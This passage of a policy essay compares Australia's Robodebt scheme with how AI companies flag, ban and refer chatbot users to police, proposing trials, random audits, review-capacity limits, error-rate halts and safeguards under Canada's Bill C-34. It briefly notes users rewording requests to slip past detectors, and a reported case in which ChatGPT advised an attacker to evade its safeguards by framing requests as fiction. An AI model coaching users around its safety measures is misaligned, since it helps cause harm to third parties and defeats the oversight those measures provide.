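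The judges agreed unanimously on 41 of their 48 ratings, and most of the disagreements were about how severe a risk must be and how much companies disclose in advance or hand over. A company may also have internal rules that its public documents don't mention. In the Florida case, Anthropic's staff reviewed the messages, although the study found no public statement that they would. But users can rely only on what they can read, so the third premise's claim about opacity holds for all six companies.

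Google's handling of suspected child abuse images shows how a severe sanction can outlast the suspicion that prompted it. Two fathers photographed their young sons for medical reasons, and Google flagged the pictures, closed the fathers' accounts and reported both men. Police cleared them, but Google refused to restore the accounts. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, criticised the company for second-guessing even the police. A fair comparison has to treat each sanction separately, because one company may impose both the mildest sanctions and the most severe.

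### Opponents who adapt

Most people accused under Robodebt were not trying to evade the system, but some chatbot users reword their requests until one gets through. An AI company therefore has to keep changing its detectors, and it has better reasons than a benefits agency to keep parts of them secret.

But adaptation can make false accusations a larger share of all accusations. Suppose a detector flags 90 dangerous users and 1,000 innocent ones, so its precision is 8.3%. If half of the dangerous users learn to avoid it and the innocent ones don't change their behavior, it flags 45 dangerous users and the same 1,000 innocent ones, and precision falls to 4.3%. Daniel has no reason to disguise his questions about hospital drugs, so he is still just as likely to be flagged. De Mello Barreto adds that a banned user can move to another company's model.

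Card fraudsters adapt too, and banks manage because they keep learning which alerts were right. An AI company that lacks that information could make its detector worse without noticing. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) argues that moderation with language models needs continuous auditing, because companies update the models often and the same model may not give the same answer twice. Averaging, by contrast, was wrong in the same way every time, which helped claimants' lawyers show what was wrong with it.

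### Models that read context

A language model can check Daniel's questions against his draft chapters, which may well reduce the number of obvious false positives. Robodebt had no comparable check, because a claimant's fortnightly wages can't be calculated from her annual income. But even the full chat contains only what the user wrote, so it won't show whether a user who writes nothing about guns has one at home, which is Diab's point.

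AI could also make it easier for people to defend themselves, which would weaken the third premise more than better detection would. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests that an AI system could explain a government decision to a claimant, list the evidence that would strengthen her case and tell her the deadline. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* describes conversational agents that take a user's side of the story and summarise it for a human reviewer. Such a system might have told Joan to phone the shop.

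An explanation helps only if it gives the real reason for a decision. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* warns that an agency could manipulate the system to produce justifications that discourage appeals, though it adds that officials can do the same in letters they write themselves. A banned user also needs the company to disclose what it flagged, because an AI assistant cannot help rebut evidence it has not been given. AI could therefore make it much cheaper for users to defend themselves, but the accusing company controls whether it does.

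### When a miss could be catastrophic

Failing to catch a bioterrorist could lead to thousands of deaths, which is far worse than losing some public money to a benefit cheat. De Mello Barreto treats biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure as the cases that might justify mandatory monitoring. A company that faces such risks should accept many more false positives than a benefits agency, and the comparison with Robodebt is no reason to accept fewer.

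This argument justifies a lower threshold, but it doesn't justify mistreating the additional people who get flagged. If a company flags ten times as many innocent people to catch one more attacker, ten times as many people need a way to clear their names. A good appeals process takes staff time, and it rarely requires letting a suspect continue dangerous work during the appeal. The argument also applies only to dangers on the scale of a pandemic. Anthropic also bans users for breaching its terms or its rules on supported countries, and the threat of a pandemic doesn't excuse errors in those bans.

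### Which lessons transfer

With these objections taken into account, some lessons from the inquiries apply to AI companies almost unchanged, and others depend on facts about governments.

| Lesson | How well it transfers | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One fault in shared software can harm everyone it reaches | Strongly | A company's classifier, like an agency's program, applies the same rule to every case, and Discord's bug had this effect at a private firm |
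| Few successful appeals do not prove few errors | Strongly | Both kinds of enforcer hear mainly from people who complain, and innocent people often give up |
| A missing answer is weak evidence of guilt | Strongly | Its value depends on how often innocent people stay silent, whoever sent the question |
| An accusation should not rest on a record that leaves out the deciding facts | Strongly for referrals, partly for bans | A chat log rarely shows what someone will do, but it can show a breach of the company's rules |
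| Slow redress turns small errors into serious harm | Partly | This is true of bans and referrals, but a diverted request needs little redress |
| People must be able to see the rule and the evidence | Partly | Adaptive opponents justify hiding some details of detection, though not the sanction itself |
| The accuser should carry the burden of proof | Partly | It fits bans and referrals, while access to a risky tool can reasonably require a licence |
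| Savings targets distort enforcement | Hardly | A company earns nothing from banning a customer |
| Officials must check a scheme against the law before it starts | Hardly | Companies write most of the rules they enforce, although privacy law limits what they may disclose |
| Systems of this kind usually fail | Not at all | Inquiries examine failures, so they provide no failure rate |

The entry on savings targets could change. After Tumbler Ridge, Canada's justice minister said the government would regulate AI companies if OpenAI did not make changes. Geist (2026), who writes on technology law, warns that making companies liable for not reporting private conversations would encourage them to watch their users more closely. If a law punished companies for missing threats but not for making false reports, each extra referral would protect them, much as each extra debt helped Australia's budget.

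## Safeguards that follow from the evidence

A law can also make an enforcer look for its own mistakes. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme wanted this for the Australian government, and two of its 2023 recommendations dealt with automated decisions. One was a consistent legal framework under which, IDM reports, people affected by a decision should have a clear path to review, departments should explain their automation in plain language, and independent experts should be able to examine the rules and algorithms. The other was a new or expanded body with the power to "monitor and audit" automated decisions. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the body would check how the systems work technically and whether they are fair, unbiased and easy to use.

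### Australia three years later

The government accepted the recommendations or agreed to them in principle, but on automation it promised only to consider a legal framework and an auditing agency (iTnews, *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*). A public consultation ran from November 2024 to January 2025 (Attorney-General's Department, *Automated Decision-Making Reform*, 2025). In July 2026 the government announced that the Attorney-General would lead work on a framework (Pollock, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*, 2026). By September Australia had a new appeals tribunal, but neither recommendation on automation was law.

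Meanwhile, agencies continued to automate. For most of a year, a program made the final decisions on older Australians' support packages, and staff could not override results they thought were wrong, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*. After complaints, an Ombudsman's investigation and a revolt in the Senate, the government allowed corrections, but only of "clearly incorrect" results. Santow and Sacher (2026) warned in June that a bill on the national disability insurance scheme would permit more automated decisions with few safeguards.

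Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September. It would require agencies to disclose where they use automation, let people override high-risk decisions, and offer a fast right of review (Kate Chaney MP, *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*, 2026). Organisations for older and disabled people have called for similar protections. According to a news report reproduced by Kate Chaney MP (2026), the government was unlikely to support the bill because it was still developing its own safeguards.

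Overrides and reviews mainly help when somebody already suspects a result is wrong. Michigan's staff handled thousands of files without noticing that averaged wages proved nothing, so an enforcer also needs ways to find faults that nobody has complained about.

### Trials on cases with known answers

An enforcer can test its program on cases whose answers it already knows before it penalises anyone. Joan's agency could take 1,000 old files that staff had settled using payslips, hide the outcomes and compare them with the program's findings. A chatbot company could use past conversations with people it later learned more about, including novelists, penetration testers and real offenders. The enforcer should set a pass mark in advance and count false positives and false negatives separately, both overall and for any group whose records might be unusual, as Northern Ireland's were for HMRC.

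A small trial cannot rule out a large number of false flags. If a detector flags none of 300 innocent people, the company can be 95% confident only that its false positive rate is below 1%. Among 1.2 billion users, that could mean nearly 12 million false flags.

A trial can also mislead if violators are more common in it than among real users. In a trial with 1,000 violators and 1,000 innocent people, the detector in the earlier chatbot example would have a precision of about 99.9%, but only 0.09% among the chatbot's users. The company should therefore use the trial to measure the two error rates, then calculate precision from a realistic base rate.

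A company rarely learns which of its users were dangerous, so it has few confirmed cases for testing a detector of violence. Experts can write test conversations, but these may be easier to recognise than real ones. The company can also run a silent trial, in which the detector checks live traffic without triggering sanctions and staff read a sample of its flags. Staff can still act on urgent cases themselves.

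A trial is a safeguard only if the enforcer must act on its results. Australia launched Robodebt despite the poor results of its 2014 test, so a rule on trials should forbid sanctions until the system passes. HMRC changed its process after a successful pilot, so the rule should also require a new trial whenever the enforcer changes the data, the threshold or the order of the checks.

### Random audits of bans

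After launch, an enforcer needs to check the decisions that people do not appeal. Anthropic closed 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, and about 96.5% of those bans were not appealed. An enforcer can check such bans with a random audit, in which someone who had no part in the original decisions reviews a sample of them.

Suppose that 1% of the bans are wrong and the auditors examine 1,500. They should find about 15 mistakes. With an error rate p and a sample of n bans, the margin of error at 95% confidence is:

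margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n) = 1.96 × √(0.01 × 0.99 / 1,500) ≈ 0.005

With a margin of error of half a percentage point, the auditors could say that between about 0.5% and 1.5% of all bans were wrong. Out of 11.4 million banned accounts, that is 57,000 to 171,000, with a central estimate of 114,000. Even the low end is higher than the 42,000 bans that Anthropic reversed on appeal.

The margin of error depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the total number of bans, so a company with ten times as many bans could also use a sample of 1,500. At half an hour per ban, the audit would take one person 750 hours, or about 19 weeks of work.

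An overall sample provides little information about rare kinds of ban. If 10,000 of the bans were for apparently planning violence, the 1,500 files would probably include only one or two of them. The company should draw a separate sample for such a serious accusation. If half of those bans were wrong, a sample of 400 files would estimate the error rate to within about five percentage points.

Auditors' own mistakes can distort the measured error rate. If 1% of bans are wrongful and auditors catch all of them, but also mark 1% of the justified bans as wrongful, the measured rate will be about 2%. Two auditors should therefore judge each case separately, with a third to settle disagreements. They should also be able to ask the banned user for an explanation, since a writer's chats, for example, may not include the chapters that would clear him.

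Random sampling is much worse at finding missed threats. If one user in a million is planning violence, a random sample of 1,500 unflagged users will almost certainly include none of them. A company would do better to sample the flags its reviewers dismissed and the accounts it banned without telling the police. Diab reports that OpenAI's chief executive made a similar commitment in March 2026, when he assured Canada's AI minister that the company would re-examine past cases under its new referral criteria.

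### Limits tied to review capacity

Limiting the number of unreviewed sanctions limits how many people a new fault can harm before anyone notices. If staff can review R cases a week and the company promises a review within T weeks, it should have no more than R × T unreviewed sanctions in force. For example, 300 reviewers who spend half an hour on each case can handle 24,000 cases a week, so a company that promises a review within a week can have up to 24,000 unreviewed bans at any time.

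Applying this limit to every ban would be very expensive. Anthropic closes about 440,000 accounts a week, so it would need some 5,500 reviewers, even though many of the accounts may be run by scripts. For bulk abuse, a company could use a looser limit, such as stopping automatic bans in a category once appeals in it have waited two weeks. The strict limit makes more sense for suspected violence, or for a public agency that takes people's money. If HMRC had been allowed to open new child benefit enquiries only as fast as it closed old ones, it would have suspended far fewer eligible parents.

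Attackers could exploit a limit by creating thousands of obviously abusive accounts to fill the queue. The company should therefore reserve some reviewers for the most serious flags and be free to use a mild measure, such as a weaker model, while other cases wait. It should also be allowed to exceed the limit if it suspects something like a biological attack, provided it explains each exception to an outside auditor afterwards.

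### An error rate that halts the system

An enforcer can decide in advance at what error rate it will suspend automatic sanctions. Suppose a company considers it tolerable for 2% of its bans to be wrongful, but unacceptable for 10% to be. Each week, auditors check 100 recent bans chosen at random. The table compares two rules for when to suspend automatic bans.

| Stop if the auditors find | Chance of stopping in the first week if 10% of bans are wrong | Chance of at least one needless stop in a year if 2% are wrong |
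|---|---|---|
| 6 or more wrongful bans | 94% | 56% |
| 8 or more wrongful bans | 79% | 5% |

The second rule is probably better, because its chance of stopping a system with a 10% error rate rises to 96% by the end of the second week. Either rule would almost certainly have stopped Michigan's automatic fraud findings within a week if the auditors had checked them against weekly wages and asked claimants for their side.

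After a halt, the software can keep flagging cases, but staff have to make each decision. The enforcer should also recheck the sanctions it has imposed since the last satisfactory sample. Someone outside the programme should decide when to restart it, since its managers may have a target to meet or savings to protect.

The error rate that triggers a halt has to suit the sanction. Anthropic's biology classifier was meant to divert many harmless requests, so a 10% limit would have switched it off on its first day. Diverting a biologist's request to a fallback inconveniences them only a little, while switching off the classifier might help someone make a weapon.

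The four measures have different costs:

| Measure | Speed | Privacy | Missed threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial on known cases | Delays the launch, perhaps by months | The enforcer keeps and reads real people's records | Dangerous users stay active unless staff act on urgent flags |
| Random audit | Does not delay sanctions, but takes staff time | Auditors read the files of people who did not ask for a review | Auditors may reinstate a dangerous user by mistake |
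| Capacity limit | Flags wait when the queue is full | Staff read more conversations | Some dangerous users stay active while they wait |
| Halting rate | Decisions slow down after each halt | Weekly samples expose more files | Staff may miss users whom the software would have stopped |

### Matching the proof to the sanction

These burdens are easier to justify for some sanctions than for others. The next table lists the evidence an enforcer should have before it acts and what it owes the person afterwards.

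| Sanction | Before it takes effect | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked or diverted answer | A classifier's score is enough | A visible notice, and audits of a sample |
| Ban | A trained reviewer reads the conversation and finds a breach; software may act alone against obvious bulk abuse | An appeal to somebody else, and random audits |
| Debt or penalty | Evidence of the disputed fact, such as weekly wages; silence does not count | No collection during an appeal |
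| Referral to the police | Two reviewers separately find signs of real danger after reading the whole conversation, including the chatbot's replies | A record of the outcome, and an audit of every referral |

Better proof does not always mean a higher probability. Under the threshold rule, a company could be right to report someone with only a 2% chance of attacking. Reviewers need not believe an attack will happen, but they should read everything available before reporting and tell the police how uncertain they are. If an attack seems hours away, one reviewer should be able to call the police and have a colleague check the decision afterwards.

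### Canada's Bill C-34

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, in June 2026, four months after the Tumbler Ridge attack. The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* lists three duties for chatbot services: reduce the risk of harmful content, reduce the risk of harmful behaviour by the chatbot, and take emergency measures in a crisis. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reports that on 5 December a House of Commons committee had one day of public testimony left and expected to consider amendments in the new year. The government has a majority, so the bill will probably pass.

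If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, C-34 would require the company to interrupt the chat and refer the user to a suitable crisis service. The company would also have to describe any procedure it has for alerting the police and disclose how often it alerts them, according to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault. C-34 would not require companies to report dangerous users to the police. A new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, could issue guidance on when companies should do so, according to GALA, an alliance of advertising lawyers.

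Supporters of the bill include the culture minister, Marc Miller, and a paediatrician who urged MPs to pass it quickly, according to The Canadian Press' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking* (2026). Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who founded an AI safety group, calls it an important first step whose value depends on the details, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026).

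British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, wants to go further by changing the Criminal Code. She renewed her call in September, after the magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had advised the Tumbler Ridge killer to get around its safeguards by presenting her requests as fiction. The justice minister's office replied that criminal law already applies to technology companies, according to The Canadian Press' *Parliament to address AI safety* (2026). If Mother Jones is right, the chatbot's answers were part of the problem, and C-34's duties on harmful content address that more directly than a reporting duty would.

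The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian legal advocacy group campaigning against the bill, argues in *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* that unclear duties and heavy penalties will lead companies to monitor users more closely and send false positives to the police. It adds that police could then read private messages they would otherwise need a judge's permission to see. The government's own legal assessment, Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), lists protection against unreasonable search among the rights the bill may affect.

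The law firm DLA Piper (2026) puts the penalties at up to C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater, and up to C$20 million or 5% for the most serious offences. The group's suggestion that a "crisis service" might include the police is speculative, but its point about incentives is strong.

A company could defend itself by showing due diligence, according to GALA. The Commission could treat trials, audits and adequate staffing as evidence of diligence, so that a company could not protect itself simply by sending more reports. The Commission should also ask for more than the number of police notifications, because a company that makes 500 a year might be careful or reckless, and only an audit of those cases would show which.

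### Should reporting be compulsory?

Some people also want a duty to report. An article in News Arena India proposes a narrow duty to warn that would apply only after software had flagged a user and people had reviewed the case. It would cover the most serious and credible threats first. Human review would remove many false positives, but the proposal still depends on reviewers having enough time and evidence.

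Diab opposes compulsory reporting because companies would report ambiguous conversations to protect themselves, and people might stop confiding in chatbots. He prefers voluntary standards developed with police and health professionals. OpenAI has promised to set up a direct line to Canada's federal police and to refine its criteria with outside experts. In her February letter, O'Leary also offered to help develop best practices for the whole industry. Voluntary standards are quicker to revise than a statute, but a company can abandon them, and nobody can require it to show that they work.

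Diab also discusses a compromise in which companies would report to an independent body of threat-assessment specialists. Canada already has something similar for banks, which report suspicious transactions to a financial intelligence agency that decides what to pass on. He objects that the specialists would still start with fragments of conversation. That is true, but with lawful access to police records, they might also have learned about the guns and the earlier police visits to the killer's home, which OpenAI could not see. They would be a useful second check because they would draw on different evidence.

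It would also create a public body that combines people's private chats with their police records and perhaps their health records, much as the Dutch SyRI system linked people's files. Parliament would need to limit what the specialists could search and how long they could keep what they found, and to fund enough specialists. If a reporting duty produced 13,000 reports a year, about the number in the earlier two-check example, and each took ten hours to assess, the body would need around 70 full-time specialists. With only ten, its backlog would grow every week.

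Several American laws require a milder response. According to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws*, all 12 enacted state laws on companion chatbots require operators to direct suicidal users to crisis services. The Connecticut and Rhode Island laws also cover users who talk about harming others. A California bill, as described by the state Assembly, would require a warning when a user's statements reasonably indicate an intent to harm themselves or someone else. A warning does little harm to the many innocent people who see one by mistake, though it will not stop a determined attacker.

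### Sharing lists of banned users

A user banned by one company can open an account with another the same day, so companies have a reason to warn each other. They already share some information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among the Forum's members, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities. It is unclear how the agreement works in practice. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that three of these companies were using the Forum to detect attempts to copy their models.

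These companies evidently support sharing when it protects their own technology. A shared list of people banned for suspected violence would be a much bigger step, and none of them has publicly committed to one. Groups that object to companies passing private chats to the police would probably object to passing them to competitors too.

The main risk is that sharing bans amplifies errors. Suppose one company wrongly bans 114,000 people, and a quarter of them also use a second company's chatbot. If the second company bans everyone on the first company's list, 28,500 people will lose another account because of the same mistakes. A third company may then treat the two bans as independent evidence, although the second company copied the first.

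Companies could reduce this risk by treating an entry on the list as a reason to review the user's conduct on their own service before imposing a ban. Entries should come only from categories that an audit has found reliable, expire after a fixed time, and disappear from every company's list when an appeal succeeds. Unless an investigation is still under way, the user should also learn who supplied the entry so she knows where to appeal.

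Replacing names with digital fingerprints offers limited privacy. There are only about ten billion possible ten-digit phone numbers, so a computer can fingerprint all of them and find the one that matches a given fingerprint. Phone companies also reassign old numbers, so a new owner could inherit the previous owner's ban.

### OpenAI's Community Safety Report

OpenAI's Community Safety Report, due in early 2027, will explain how the company trains its systems to detect and respond to violence, and will include anonymised examples, according to Rijo. OpenAI has promised "meaningful findings", but the company will decide which findings qualify.

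Few people would object to more openness. O'Leary had already promised Canada's ministers transparency about police referrals, and C-34 would make some openness compulsory in Canada. Critics will probably complain that OpenAI publishes too little, or mostly its successes, as with the two referrals it has highlighted so far.

Random audits would be the best answer to that complaint. OpenAI could publish the share of its bans for violence that were wrong, and the share of dismissed flags that reviewers should have escalated, with a margin of error for each. At the third-quarter rate, it makes about 400 referrals every six months, so it could ask the police about all of them instead of a sample and report how many were dismissed, investigated or prosecuted. Many of the latest cases will still be open when the first edition appears, so each edition should update the previous one's figures. To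 protect individuals, OpenAI could combine the figures for countries that received only a few referrals.

An outside auditor should choose which bans and dismissed flags to examine. If OpenAI chose them itself, it could make its error rate look as low as it liked.
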